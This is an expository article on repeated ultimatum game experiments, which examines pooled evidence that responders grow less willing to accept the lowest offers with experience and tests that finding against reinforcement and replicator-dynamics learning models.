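# Norm learning in repeated ultimatum games: why acceptance of low offers falls with experience

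## The ultimatum game and how it is repeated with strangers

The ultimatum game is a bargaining experiment for two people. The proposer offers a way to split a sum of money, and the responder accepts or rejects it. If the responder accepts, they split the money as proposed; otherwise, both get nothing. Economists and psychologists have published thousands of versions since 1982, largely because responders keep rejecting small offers, which a person who wanted only money would never do.

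Cooper and Dutcher (2011), in *The dynamics of responder behavior in ultimatum games*, pooled the data from seven papers and found that experienced responders were slightly more willing to accept high offers and slightly less willing to accept the lowest ones. The first formal models of learning in this game had implied that responders would slowly stop rejecting low offers, since repeated play gives them many chances to notice that rejecting 2 units out of 10 earns nothing and accepting them earns 2. Researchers have proposed several explanations for why experience makes responders less willing to accept the lowest offers, and all of them depend on details of how the game works and how experimenters repeat it.

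### The rules, and how a player who wants only money would play

In a game with a pie (the sum to be divided) of 10 units, the proposer offers the responder a whole number of units from 0 to 10. If he offers 3 and she accepts, she gets 3 and he keeps 7. If she rejects the offer, both get 0.

The responder's decision is easy because she moves last, sees the offer, and chooses between that amount and zero. Cooper and Kagel (2013), in *Other-Regarding Preferences*, point out that she doesn't need to reason backward through later moves or guess what the other player will do. If she cares only about her own money, she accepts 1 as readily as 5, and only an offer of 0 leaves her indifferent. The pooled result is odd partly because it is hard to see what a responder has left to learn.

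A proposer who expects the responder to reason this way offers 1, or 0 if he expects her to accept even that. Game theorists call this a subgame perfect equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which each player's choice is the best available at every point the game could reach, including those it never reaches.

Nash equilibrium, a weaker and more common idea than subgame perfection, requires only that neither player could gain by switching strategy while the other's stays the same. Suppose the responder's rule is to reject anything under 4. The proposer's best reply is to offer exactly 4, which leaves him 6; offering 5 would leave him 5, and offering 3 would leave him nothing. The responder can't do better either, because her rule would cost her money only if he offered less than 4, which he never does. So a 6–4 split is a Nash equilibrium. The same argument works with a cut-off of 2 or 7,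 and Güth and Kocher (2013), in *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments*, note that every possible division of the pie is a Nash equilibrium of this kind. Subgame perfection eliminates all but the most lopsided of them. A responder who wanted only money would accept a 3 if she were offered it, so the proposer has no reason to believe she would follow her rule.

The game has many Nash equilibria, so equal splits are not much of a problem for game theory. Güth, who helped run the first experiment, and Kocher consider the rejections the main problem. A responder who refuses 2 out of 10 gives up her own 2 and deprives the proposer of 8, so neither self-interest nor a wish to maximize the total payoff can explain her choice.

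### What people do in a single game

Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze (1982), in *An experimental analysis of ultimatum bargaining*, ran the first ultimatum game experiment, with 4 to 10 German marks to divide. Seven of the 21 proposers offered exactly half, and the mean offer was 37%, according to Falk's lecture slides, *Bargaining experiments*. One responder turned down 1.20 marks out of 4.

Later experiments have mostly repeated the pattern. Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen (2003), in *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments*, collected 75 results from 37 papers and found a mean offer of 40% of the pie and a mean rejection rate of 16%. In Falk's table of 875 offers, 71% were between 40% and 50% of the pie and no more than 3.8% were below a fifth of it. Because very low offers are so rare, it is harder to study how responders treat them.

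Responders almost always accept offers of 40% to 50%. Below that, acceptance falls as offers get smaller, and according to Güth and Kocher it drops quickly towards zero below 20%. *Social preferences across different populations* (2017) makes the milder claim that most responders reject offers of 20% or less. The milder claim fits the pooled result better, since experience could hardly lower an acceptance rate already close to zero. A few responders also reject offers of more than half.

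Proposers seem to anticipate rejections. Given how often responders refuse, the offer that earns a proposer the most money is around 40% to 50% of the pie, which is about what proposers offer. Cooper and Kagel describe a test of this by Forsythe and colleagues, who took away the responder's right to reject, a variant called the dictator game. The most common offer fell from half the pie to nothing. Some proposers still gave half, so generosity explains some of what proposers offer in the ultimatum game, but much of it looks like an effort to avoid rejection.

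Responders react mainly to their share of the pie, and much less to the amount of money. In the data of Oosterbeek and colleagues, making an average-sized pie 48% larger lowered the rejection rate by the same amount as raising the responder's share by one percentage point. For a responder offered 4 units out of 10, the larger pie would add almost 2 units, and the extra percentage point would add a tenth of a unit.

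These patterns come mostly from experiments with students in rich countries, and they don't hold everywhere. Among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon, the mean offer was 26%, and responders rejected only one offer in 21.

### Ten rounds against changing partners

To study learning, experimenters have people play the same game again and again. Cooper and Kagel describe the typical design: ten rounds, a different partner each time, and fixed roles, so that a responder stays a responder throughout. At the end the experimenter draws one round at random and pays out only that one, on top of a small fee for showing up. (Some experiments run much longer. Güth and Kocher cite one by Avrahami and colleagues with 100 rounds, in which proposers quickly came to offer, and responders to demand, an equal share.)

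Paying players for one randomly chosen round in ten keeps them from feeling richer as the session goes on. It also lowers the expected loss from rejecting an offer. A responder who refuses $2 in one round gives up a one-in-ten chance of $2, or 20 cents on average.

Partners change between rounds to keep players from building reputations with each other. Suppose a responder instead faces the same proposer for all ten rounds and gets an offer of 2 in the first. If she rejects it, he may decide that she is tough and offer 4 from then on. She would lose 2 units in the first round and gain 2 extra in each of the nine later rounds, 18 in all. With fixed partners, an experimenter therefore can't easily tell whether she rejected the offer to earn more later or because she minds unfair treatment.

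Under stranger matching, the experimenter randomly re-pairs the players before every round and keeps them anonymous. This weakens the motive but doesn't remove it. With ten proposers, the responder has roughly a 61% chance of meeting her first proposer again in the remaining nine rounds, though neither will know it. On average she meets him 0.9 times. If her rejection permanently raises his offer from 2 to 4, she can expect to get back 1.8 units, slightly less than the 2 she gave up. With only five proposers, she would meet him 1.8 times on average and get back 3.6, so whether she gains from rejecting depends on the size of the group.

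Under absolute stranger matching, no pair ever meets twice, so if a responder's rejection teaches a proposer to offer more, his better offers go to other people. She could still gain indirectly if those people then became more demanding and taught the proposers she has yet to meet, but probably few responders count on that. The papers that Cooper and Dutcher pooled include both kinds of matching.

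### Direct response and the strategy method

Experimenters also differ in how they collect the responder's decision. With direct response, the responder sees the actual offer and accepts or rejects it. This method is more common and more natural, but it yields very little information per round. If a responder accepts an offer of 4, the experimenter does not learn whether she would have accepted 2.

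The strategy method avoids this problem. Before seeing any offer, the responder states which offers she would accept, either by answering for every possible offer or by naming the smallest offer she would take, called her acceptance threshold. Asking only for a threshold is quicker, but it misses the occasional person who would reject 8 out of 10 as too generous.

The strategy method is useful for research on learning because the experimenter can follow a responder's threshold from round to round even if nobody ever makes her a low offer. But people may decide differently about an offer they are only imagining. Oosterbeek and colleagues found that, after allowing for the size of the offers, rejection rates were about 13 percentage points higher in studies that used the strategy method, which is a large difference when the average rate is 16%. However, they were comparing different studies,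 which may have differed in other ways too. *The strategy versus the direct-response method* (Brandts and Charness, 2011) surveyed 29 existing comparisons of the two methods, 16 of which found no difference. Since the question is still open, it would be risky to mix the two kinds of data when looking for a small change over time. Cooper and Dutcher used only direct-response data.

### Why offer size has to be held constant

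With direct response, responders decide only on the offers that proposers choose to make, and proposers are learning too. A change in the overall rejection rate over a session may therefore come from changes in responders' behavior, in the offers, or in both.

In the first ultimatum game experiment, Güth and colleagues had their subjects play again a week later, and this time responders rejected 5 of the 21 offers. The week's experience may not explain these rejections, because the offers had also changed. The mean offer had dropped from 37% to 32% of the pie, and only two proposers offered an equal split. Responders would therefore have had more low offers to reject even if their standards had stayed the same.

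An invented example shows how misleading the overall rate can be. Twenty responders play ten rounds with a pie of 10, and every offer is either 5 or 2.

| | Offers of 5 | Accepted | Offers of 2 | Accepted | Overall rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds 1–5 | 60 | 60 (100%) | 40 | 20 (50%) | 20% |
| Rounds 6–10 | 90 | 90 (100%) | 10 | 4 (40%) | 6% |

Responders become less willing to accept an offer of 2, even though the overall rejection rate falls from 20% to 6%. The overall rate falls because proposers, having lost money on low offers, mostly stop making them. If responders had not changed at all, this shift in offers would have lowered the rate to 5%.

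The mix of offers can distort the size of an effect as well as its direction. Cooper and Kagel describe an experiment by Slonim and Roth in the Slovak Republic, with pies that ranged from 60 to 1,500 crowns. Across all offers below half the pie, the rejection rate was 26% with the smallest pies and 14% with the largest. Among offers of 40% or less, it fell from 40% to 17%. The second drop looks much larger only because it leaves out offers above 40%, which nearly everyone accepts.

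So we need to compare early and late responses to offers of the same size, rather than averages for whole studies. Oosterbeek and colleagues found no link between a study's rejection rate and whether its subjects were new to the game, even after allowing for the mean offer, but they used a single average for each study. If responders grow more willing to accept middling offers and less willing to accept tiny ones, the two changes can cancel out in that average.

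It also helps to compare each responder's own decisions across rounds, because the people who get low offers in round 9 may not be the ones who got them in round 2, and some people are more likely than others to reject low offers even in the first round.

All this requires a lot of data. In the invented table, acceptance falls from 50% to 40%, but if one more responder had accepted an offer of 2 in the later rounds, the two rates would have been identical. The table also has more low offers than a real session would. At the frequency in Falk's figures, a session with twenty responders and ten rounds would produce seven or eight offers below 20% of the pie across the early and late rounds combined.

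## What the pooled data from seven experiments show

Cooper and Dutcher got around the shortage of low offers by analysing the individual decisions from their seven papers as one data set. Cooper and Dutcher published the study in November 2011. (The publisher's web page carries a date of March 2025, but the article is the same one.)

Cooper's survey with Kagel describes the study again and covers its methods in detail. It reports the number of offers of each size, a chart of acceptance rates and the statistical significance of the main results. It omits the regression coefficients, so readers can't tell from it exactly how large the estimated effects are. Cooper also co-wrote the study, so the survey's praise for it isn't independent.

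### Which experiments went in

Cooper and Kagel list the rules for inclusion. Experiments had to use direct response, re-pair players at random between rounds, and assign the roles of proposer and responder by chance. The experimenter had to supply the pie, proposers and responders had to play equally often, and everyone had to play at least ten rounds.

Most of these rules exclude features that might change a responder's behavior for reasons unrelated to experience. For example, if a proposer has earned his position, a responder may feel that the proposer deserves more than half. But the rules also exclude some of the most useful data. In an experiment by List and Cherry, proposers earned the right to propose, and 28% of their offers were below a quarter of the pie. Such offers were much rarer in the experiments that Cooper and Dutcher pooled.

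The seven papers had quite different purposes:

- Roth, Prasnikar, Okuno-Fujiwara and Zamir (1991) compared bargaining in Jerusalem, Ljubljana, Pittsburgh and Tokyo.
- Slonim and Roth (1998) varied the stakes in the Slovak Republic.
- Duffy and Feltovich (1999) asked whether people learn differently when they can observe others.
- Anderson, Rodgers and Rodriguez (2000) studied cultural differences in attitudes toward bargaining.
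- Cooper, Feltovich, Roth and Zwick (2003) had some responders play twice as often as proposers. Only their ordinary sessions, with equal numbers on both sides, satisfy the rules.
- Andreoni, Castillo and Petrie (2007) tried to measure preferences for fairness.
- Fischbacher, Fong and Fehr (2009) looked at fairness, errors and competition.

At one point Cooper and Kagel mention six data sets instead of seven, probably because the number was left over from an earlier draft. They say only three of the six ran for more than ten rounds, so at most four of the seven did.

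### Early rounds against late rounds

Because several of the experiments stopped at round ten, the main comparison is between rounds 1–5 and rounds 6–10. These are the numbers of offers in each band, with their share of all offers in the same rounds:

| Offer, as a share of the pie | Rounds 1–5 | Rounds 6–10 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | 638 (33%) | 537 (28%) |
| 40% to just under 50% | 748 (39%) | 839 (43%) |
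| 30% to just under 40% | 310 (16%) | 376 (19%) |
| 20% to just under 30% | 142 (7%) | 123 (6%) |
| 10% to just under 20% | 71 (4%) | 42 (2%) |
| Under 10% | 26 (1%) | 14 (1%) |
| All offers | 1,935 | 1,931 |

The acceptance rate for relatively large offers rose between rounds 1–5 and rounds 6–10, while the rate for offers of 20% or less fell. Cooper and Kagel describe both changes as small.

Cooper and Dutcher then ran regressions on the whole data set, including the rounds after the tenth, to estimate how the chance of acceptance varies with experience for offers of a given size. They controlled for the session and the individual responder, so that a strict responder, or a session full of them, wouldn't be mistaken for an effect of experience. The rise in acceptance of larger offers and the fall in acceptance of small ones were both significant at the 1% level, meaning that if experience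 made no difference, chance alone would produce a change at least that large less than one time in a hundred.

An effect can be significant at the 1% level and still be small. With thousands of decisions, a regression can detect a change that nobody watching a session would notice. Cooper and Kagel conclude that the study establishes "beyond a reasonable doubt" that responders change with experience, but they also say clearly that the aggregate change is small.

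The regressions showed no further change after round ten. Cooper and Kagel point out that this fits models of learning, which predict that people learn most at the beginning. This finding is weaker evidence than the main result because at most four of the experiments went past round ten, and those later rounds would contain very few low offers if proposers kept avoiding them. A small further decline in acceptance could easily have gone unnoticed.

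### How much 153 low offers can show

About 4% of the offers (153 of 3,866) were below 20% of the pie, 97 of them in rounds 1–5 and 56 in rounds 6–10. The surprising half of the result depends heavily on these low offers.

Cooper and Kagel say that acceptance fell for offers of "20% of the pie or less", but an offer of exactly 20% falls in the chart's next band up, which runs from 20% to just under 30%. That band has 265 offers, and many of them may have been exactly 20%, since people like round numbers. So between 153 and 418 offers were at or below 20%.

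Suppose responders accepted 35% of the offers below 20% of the pie in the early rounds. With 97 early decisions and 56 late ones, acceptance would have to fall to about 20% for a simple comparison of the two rates to reach significance at the 5% level, and to about 15% to reach the 1% level. A small change would therefore not be significant at either level. Only 14 offers in the later rounds were below 10% of the pie, so a single responder changing her mind would move the acceptance rate for those offers by 7 percentage points.

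The decisions also aren't independent. A proposer who offers 10% in every round contributes ten low offers, about 7% of the total. People in the same session also share a history, because they have dealt with the same proposers. So the 153 low offers contain less information than 153 offers from unrelated games would.

The regressions could find a small change significant partly because they used more information than a comparison of two rates does. A responder who has accepted several offers of 30% is probably fairly lenient, so her rejection of a 15% offer in round 9 is more surprising than the same rejection from someone who turns down nearly everything. Her decisions about middling offers thus help the regression estimate how likely she was to accept the low one.

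A regression may also use middling offers in a more questionable way, by assuming that the effect of experience changes smoothly with the size of the offer. The many decisions about offers of 20% to 40% then help to determine the slope, so the estimated fall in acceptance of low offers is partly an extrapolation from them. Treating low offers as a separate category avoids this but leaves less data to work with. Cooper and Kagel don't say which form the regressions took, but the fall also appears in the plain acceptance rates in their chart, so it isn't purely a product of the equation.

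More data support the rise in acceptance of larger offers. Responders accept nearly all offers of 40% or more, so most of the room for acceptance to rise is between 20% and 40%. The data contain 452 early offers and 499 late ones in that range. If responders accept around 60% of these, a rise of about 6 percentage points would be significant at the 5% level even in a simple comparison.

Pooling the data makes it possible to detect this change. If the offers below 20% were divided evenly among the seven experiments, each would have about 14 early and 8 late. Even if responders accepted 5 of the 14 early offers and none of the 8 late ones, the difference wouldn't be significant at the 5% level. So it's not surprising that individual studies usually found no significant change in responders (Cooper and Kagel give Slonim and Roth as an example). Those studies couldn't have detected a change of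 this size, so their null results are weak evidence against the pooled result.

The pooled data contain few cases of the same person responding to low offers twice. If each responder played all ten rounds, the 3,866 decisions came from about 387 responders, who received an average of 0.4 offers below 20% each. If these offers had been distributed randomly among responders, only about a dozen people would have received one in both halves of the session. The true number may be somewhat higher, because low offers were probably more common in some sessions than in others. For offers this low, the regression therefore mostly compares different people in the early and late rounds, adjusting for how strict each person seemed to be on other offers.

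### How a changing mix of players could mislead

Proposers also changed over the ten rounds, making fewer offers below 20% and fewer of half or more. The share of offers between 30% and 50% rose from 55% to 63%. The average offer was roughly 42% in both halves, estimated using the middle of each band and 50% for the top one.

Comparing offers of the same size removes most of this problem, but not all of it, because the low offers in rounds 6–10 may come from different sessions than the low offers in rounds 1–5.

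The pooled acceptance rate for low offers can rise even if no responder becomes more willing to accept them. Suppose responders in a lenient group always accept three quarters of low offers, and those in a strict group always accept one quarter. In the early rounds each group receives 12 low offers, so responders accept 9 in the lenient group and 3 in the strict group, which is 12 out of 24, or 50%. Proposers in the strict group get more rejections, so by the late rounds they make only 4 low offers, and responders accept 1. Proposers in the lenient group still make 8, and responders accept 6. The pooled acceptance rate is now 7 out of 12, or 58%.

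If this kind of bias were the only one, Cooper and Dutcher's raw figures would understate the true fall in acceptance. But a bias in the other direction is also plausible. In Slonim and Roth's experiment, proposers who started with low offers raised them faster when the stakes were high, and responders also rejected least when the stakes were high. Low offers would therefore disappear first from the sessions with the most lenient responders. A growing share of the remaining low offers would come from low-stakes sessions, where responders were stricter, so the pooled acceptance rate for low offers would fall even if no one had learned anything.

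Differences between locations could have a similar effect. Roth and his colleagues found lower offers in Jerusalem than in the other three cities, so one city may have supplied a large share of the low offers, and that share may have differed between early and late rounds.

The session controls are important because they account for location and stakes, which are the same for everyone within a session in these experiments. Proposers and responders in a session are matched at random, so proposers can't aim low offers at responders who are likely to accept them.

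The controls for session and person may not remove every difference between groups. Such a control usually raises or lowers the chance of acceptance for offers of every size together, but two groups might agree about offers of 35% and disagree only about offers of 15%. The control would then remove only part of the difference between them, and some of the rest could look like an effect of experience. This would require a rather specific pattern and seems less likely than a real change in responders, but it's hard to rule out with so few low offers.

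### The effect of the preceding offer

Cooper and Dutcher also found that responders were more likely to accept an offer when the offer they had received in the previous round was lower. For example, someone offered 3 out of 10 is more likely to accept if she has just been offered 2 than if she has just been offered 5.

Cooper and Kagel call this relationship strong, in contrast to the small change over time. Individual responders can react a good deal to the offers they have seen while the acceptance rate for the whole session hardly moves, because their reactions largely cancel out. In any round, some responders have just had a disappointing offer, which makes them more willing to accept, and others have had a generous one, which makes them less willing. Many of them move from one group to the other in the next round.

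In some ways the preceding-offer result is better evidence than the comparison of early and late rounds, because it doesn't depend on the 153 lowest offers. Every decision after round one has a preceding offer, and about a thousand of those decisions in the first ten rounds involved a current offer below 40%, which responders might reasonably accept or reject.

The matching also helps, because responders don't choose their proposers. Within a session, it is largely luck whether a responder gets a 2 or a 5 before she gets a 3, so the preceding offer is something like a small random treatment. Differences between sessions aren't random. Proposers in a lenient group can keep making low offers, so low preceding offers and high acceptance would occur together even if every responder ignored the past. The session and individual controls again have to account for this.

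A low preceding offer could have this effect for several reasons. Cooper and Kagel suggest that it lowers the responder's expectations of proposers, so the next offer seems less unkind. But responders often reject low offers and earn nothing. A responder who has just done so may be reluctant to earn nothing twice in a row, or may already have vented her annoyance. Comparing responders who accepted a given preceding offer with those who rejected the same offer would help separate these explanations, though imperfectly, since people who accept an offer of 2 are more lenient to begin with.

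Cooper and Dutcher used both results to compare three kinds of model. If responders have fixed tastes about how money is divided, neither experience nor another proposer's offer in the previous round should change what they accept. If they gradually learn which choice pays more, they should become more willing to accept offers of every size, including the lowest. Models of reciprocity, in which responders punish unkind proposers, can fit both results if responders judge kindness by the offers they have come to expect. Cooper and Dutcher concluded that the data fit reciprocity best. The fall in acceptance of low offers doesn't fit the simple versions of the other two models, so the comparison depends heavily on the part of the data with the fewest observations.

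### Comparing studies, and comparing people with long laboratory careers

Oosterbeek and colleagues found no link between experience and rejection rates in their study averages, but their data are poorly suited to this question. They were mainly interested in differences between countries. When a paper reported first-round results separately, they used only those. This was sensible for comparing countries, but it left out the later rounds, in which responders might have changed their behavior.

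Three quarters of their 75 results come from a first or only round. To estimate the effect of experience, they had to compare these with the remaining quarter, which came from different studies with different people. They acknowledge that an average is a crude summary of ultimatum game data, and say they would have liked to know how widely offers varied within each study. Nine of the 75 results also lack a rejection rate.

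The two changes could nearly cancel out in a study's average. In the pooled data, offers below 20% make up 4% of all offers, and offers between 20% and 40% make up a quarter. If acceptance of offers below 20% fell by 10 percentage points, the overall rejection rate would rise by 0.4 points. If acceptance of offers between 20% and 40% rose by 2 points, the overall rejection rate would fall by 0.5 points. The net change would be a fall of 0.1 points, which is too small for any comparison of 75 study averages to detect.

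Experience from taking part in many different experiments might also matter. Universities recruit the same students repeatedly, and some accumulate dozens of sessions. Medda, Pelligra and Reggiani (2016), in *Does Experience Affect Fairness and Reciprocity in Lab Experiments?*, tested whether these students behave differently. They recruited 67 people at the University of Cologne who had taken part in at least 15 experiments (31 on average, and 86 in one case) and 67 who had taken part in between one and five. Everyone played four games, including an ultimatum game with a pie of 100 units. Responders decided by the strategy method, for offers from 0 to 100 in steps of 10.

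The smallest offer the veterans would accept averaged 29.3 units, against 26.6 for the novices, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.31). Medda and colleagues had expected the veterans to accept smaller offers than the novices, on the theory that people grow more selfish as they get used to the laboratory.

This doesn't rule out a modest effect, because the sample had only 134 people. After adjusting for age, gender, training in game theory and other characteristics, Medda and colleagues estimated that veterans demanded 3.4 units more, with a standard error of 2.5. The data are compatible with veterans demanding anything from about 2 units less to about 8 units more. The estimate is in the same direction as Cooper and Dutcher's result for low offers, but it is weak evidence because that range includes zero.

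More importantly, the two studies measure different things. Cooper and Dutcher's responders received a series of real offers in one session and could learn from each. The participants in Cologne answered a questionnaire about possible offers and saw no results until the session was over, so they could not learn from the game itself. Their earlier experiments may not have included an ultimatum game. And because people choose whether to return to the laboratory, the veterans may have differed from the novices from the start.

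Medda and colleagues reached the same general conclusion in the published version, *Lab-Sophistication* (2021), that laboratory experience by itself didn't significantly change how people treated each other. But veteran proposers made lower ultimatum offers to both veterans and novices when they knew how experienced their partner was.

The kind of experiments people have taken part in may matter more than the number. Medda and colleagues cite an analysis by Matthey and Regner of four studies that included ultimatum games. In that analysis, people with more experience of similar games were less generous when dividing money, but taking part in many experiments of other kinds made no such difference.

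## The view that responders learn which choice pays

In the adaptive learning account, people learn by trial and error, repeating choices that have earned them money without working out what the other player will do. Responders who learn this way and care only about money could still reject low offers for a long time if they learn very little from those offers.

Two papers written for the same symposium in 1993 make the best case for this view. In *Learning in Extensive-Form Games*, Roth and Erev (1995) simulated individual players, and in *Learning To Be Imperfect*, Gale, Binmore and Samuelson (1995) modelled whole populations. Both papers reached much the same conclusion, that proposers give up low offers faster than responders learn to accept them.

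### The Roth–Erev rule

Each player has a number, called a propensity, for every strategy open to him. After each round he adds what he earned to the propensity of the strategy he used and leaves the others alone. If he used strategy *k* and earned *x*, then

*q*ₖ(next round) = *q*ₖ(this round) + *x*

and the probability that he chooses strategy *k* is its share of the total, *q*ₖ / Σ*q*ⱼ.

The player doesn't need to know what anyone else earns or plans. The rule reproduces two patterns that psychologists have found in both people and animals: choices that turned out well become more frequent, and learning starts fast and then slows. Under this rule, learning slows because the total keeps growing, so each new payoff is a smaller part of it.

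For example, a responder might be offered 1 from a pie of 10 when her propensities for accepting and rejecting that offer are both 5. If she accepts, she earns 1, and her probability of accepting next time rises from 50% to 6/11, or 55%. If she rejects, she earns nothing and the probability stays at 50%. A proposer might likewise have a propensity of 5 for offering an equal split and 5 for offering 1. If he offers the equal split and the responder accepts, he earns 5, and his probability of offering it again rises from 50% to 10/15, or 67%, an increase of 17 percentage points compared with 5 for the responder who accepts the low offer.

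For proposers to abandon low offers, those offers must also earn them less than equal splits do. An equal split earns the proposer 5, while an offer of 1 earns him 9 if the responder accepts. The low offer therefore earns more on average once responders accept it more than five times in nine, or about 56% of the time. Responders who start by accepting 50% of low offers are already close to that rate, but real responders usually start lower.

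Suppose instead that every responder starts with a propensity of 2 for accepting an offer of 1 and 8 for rejecting it. A low offer then earns the proposer only 1.8 on average. If we follow the average propensities through ten rounds, the share of low offers falls from 50% to about 24%, while acceptance rises only from 20% to about 26%. As low offers become rarer, responders also get fewer chances to learn that accepting one pays. Roth and Erev give this as the reason play stays far from the subgame perfect equilibrium, in which the proposer offers almost nothing and the responder accepts.

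### What the simulations produced

Roth and Erev gave their simulated proposers nine possible offers and their simulated responders nine possible acceptance thresholds. They first drew each player's starting propensities at random, with a total of 10, and let pairs of players meet repeatedly. In this version, strategies disappeared permanently once their probability fell below 1%. After 100,000 rounds, only 5 of 100 pairs had 1 as their most common offer.

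The outcome in the very long run depends on the details of the model. In another version, players kept experimenting with strategies close to the ones that had worked, and old experience slowly faded. After 100,000 rounds, the most common offer was 1 or 2 in 92 of 100 pairs, and all five pairs that Roth and Erev ran for a million rounds ended at 1. But the versions produced similar results for the first few thousand rounds. Roth and Erev argue that economists should compare these rounds with experiments, since nobody plays an ultimatum game a million times.

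They then set the starting propensities from the first two rounds of the experiment in Jerusalem, Ljubljana, Pittsburgh and Tokyo. In all four cities, the most common opening proposal was an equal split. By round ten, the most common proposal in Jerusalem was to keep 60% of the pie, while in Pittsburgh and Ljubljana it was still an equal split. The simulated Jerusalem proposers typically shifted to keeping 60% by about round 4, while the simulated Ljubljana proposers still favoured equal splits after 1,000 rounds. The simulations used the same rule for every city, so the differences came entirely from the starting propensities.

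### Populations that make mistakes

Gale and colleagues worked with very large populations of proposers and responders. In their model a strategy spreads when it earns more than the average and shrinks when it earns less:

change in share = share × (strategy's payoff − average payoff)

These are the replicator dynamics, which biologists use to describe how successful types multiply. Gale and colleagues show that imitation can produce the same dynamics if people who are dissatisfied with their earnings copy the strategy of someone picked at random.

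The pie was 40 units. When every offer and every threshold started out equally common, proposers settled on an offer of 9, a little over 22% of the pie. An obvious suspicion is that this happens only because low offers die out completely, so that nobody is left to test whether responders would really refuse them. Gale and colleagues therefore added noise. A small fraction of players keep mistaking the game for some other game and pick up a strategy that doesn't suit it. With δ for that fraction and θ for the share of confused players who pick up the strategy in question, the equation becomes

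change in share = (1 − δ) × share × (payoff − average payoff) + δ × (θ − share)

Confused proposers keep making low offers, which gives responders a reason to accept them. Proposers have a reason to avoid low offers because confused responders keep bringing back high thresholds. The outcome depends mostly on which side is confused more often. The offer settled at 7 when 1% of each side was confused, and at 9 when responders were ten times as likely as proposers to be confused. It settled at 2 or 3 when proposers were ten times as likely as responders to be confused, and at 1 when they were a hundred times as likely.

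Gale and colleagues expect responders to be noisier than proposers, because people give a choice less attention when less is at stake. Near the subgame perfect equilibrium, a responder loses almost nothing by rejecting an offer, while a proposer whose offer is rejected loses almost the whole pie. When they made the amount of noise depend on the stakes, all 16 of their calculations ended at an offer of 9. They warn against attaching much importance to that number, because other assumptions about the noise give other offers.

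They also analysed a game small enough to solve by hand. The proposer can choose a 2–2 split, which the responder has to accept, or a 3–1 split in his own favour, which she can reject. He earns more on average from the 2–2 split if fewer than two thirds of responders would accept 3–1. When almost all proposers choose 2–2, a responder who would reject 3–1 loses almost nothing by it, so she has little incentive to change. Confused responders accept and reject equally often, so their mistakes move the share who would accept 3–1 towards one half. That is below two thirds, so proposers have no reason to switch.

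This outcome is stable only if responders are noisy enough, roughly 5.8 times as noisy as proposers when both sides learn at the same speed. It also depends on the payoffs. If the proposer could get 5 instead of 3 from the lopsided split, he would prefer it as soon as two fifths of responders accepted. A population in which half the responders accepted would then no longer deter him, and play would move to the subgame perfect equilibrium.

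### Why two other games end at the extreme

The learning account is more convincing if it also fits games other than the ultimatum game. Roth and Erev applied their rule to two other games in which the subgame perfect equilibrium also gives one side nearly everything. In experiments with these games, people did approach that equilibrium within ten rounds.

In the best-shot game, the first player chooses how many units of a shared good to provide, and the second player sees this choice before making her own. Both benefit from the larger of the two numbers, and each pays 82 cents for every unit they provide. In the subgame perfect equilibrium, the first player provides nothing and earns $3.70, while the second provides four units and earns $0.42.

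The second player has as little reason to learn as a responder with a low offer, since refusing to provide anything costs her only 42 cents. But the first player makes at most 42 cents if he provides the good himself, so he does better by providing nothing as long as she provides it more than about 11% of the time. In the ultimatum game, a proposer who fears rejection has a better alternative, because he can offer an equal split and keep half the pie.

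The second player's slow learning made little difference in the simulations. When both players knew each other's payoffs, the simulated first players' probability of providing nothing rose from 59% to about 78% after ten rounds and to over 90% after a hundred. The second players' probability of responding with four units rose only from 53% to about 55% after ten rounds and to about 64% after a hundred. In the experiment, every first player in this condition had learned to provide nothing before round ten.

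In the market game, nine buyers bid for one object, and the seller can accept or reject the highest bid. Losing buyers earn nothing, so their propensity to bid low doesn't grow. Prices rise until the seller gets nearly everything, which gives the seller good reason to accept. By round ten, the share of bids at the highest possible prices ranged from almost 40% to over 70%, depending on the country. One simple rule, with no taste for fairness, fits both of these games and the more moderate offers in the ultimatum game, which counts in favour of the learning account.

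### What should happen to low offers

The account predicts that a responder's probability of accepting an offer of a given size never falls with experience. Suppose she has a propensity *A* for accepting such an offer and *R* for rejecting it, and accepts with probability *A* / (*A* + *R*). If she accepts an offer of *x*, this probability rises to (*A* + *x*) / (*A* + *R* + *x*). If she rejects, she earns nothing and the probability stays the same. It should rise slowly for low offers, because *x* is small and such offers are rare, and faster for offers of around 30%. Acceptance of middling offers did rise in Cooper and Dutcher's pooled data.

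The responders in Roth and Erev's simulations choose a threshold instead of deciding separately about each offer, so luck can also affect what they learn. In one simulated pair, the probability of rejecting an offer of 2 rose to nearly 1, although rejecting it had never earned the responder anything.

For example, suppose a responder has a propensity of 5 for each of two thresholds, 2 and 3, and gets an offer of 3. She accepts it under either threshold and adds 3 to the propensity of the one she was using. If that was the threshold of 3, her probability of accepting a 2 falls from 50% to 5/13, or 38%. If it was the threshold of 2, the probability rises to 8/13, or 62%. The two cases are equally likely, so average acceptance of a 2 across many responders stays at 50%.

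When the offer is 2, responders who use the threshold of 2 accept it, and their probability of accepting another rises to 7/12, or 58%. The others reject it, earn nothing and stay at 50%. So under the basic rule, acceptance of low offers can fall for one unlucky responder, but the expected change for a large group is zero or positive. The rule therefore does not predict the small fall that Cooper and Dutcher found across seven experiments.

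In the small game of Gale and colleagues, random mistakes alone can lower acceptance of the lopsided split if more than half of responders accept it at first and hardly anyone proposes it. A defender of the account could therefore say that experienced responders reject more low offers because they have drifted into doing so. But that drift would not come from learning what pays, and its direction would depend on what confused players happen to do, which Gale and colleagues admit they can say little about.

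A more realistic learning rule would probably make the problem worse. *Experience-weighted attraction learning in normal form games* reports that tests of pure reinforcement on three sets of data from other games generally favoured a mixed rule, in which players also learn from what their unused strategies would have earned, at about half the weight of real earnings. Under this rule, a responder who rejected an offer of 1 would still add 0.5 to her propensity for accepting it, raising her probability of accepting from 50% to 5.5/10.5, or 52%.

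### Why anyone rejects in the first round

The simulated responders reject low offers at the start because Roth and Erev gave them propensities that matched what real people did in the first two rounds. Roth and Erev say they are content to leave the initial differences between countries unexplained. Their model can therefore show why rejections last, but not why players who want only money would reject anything in the first place.

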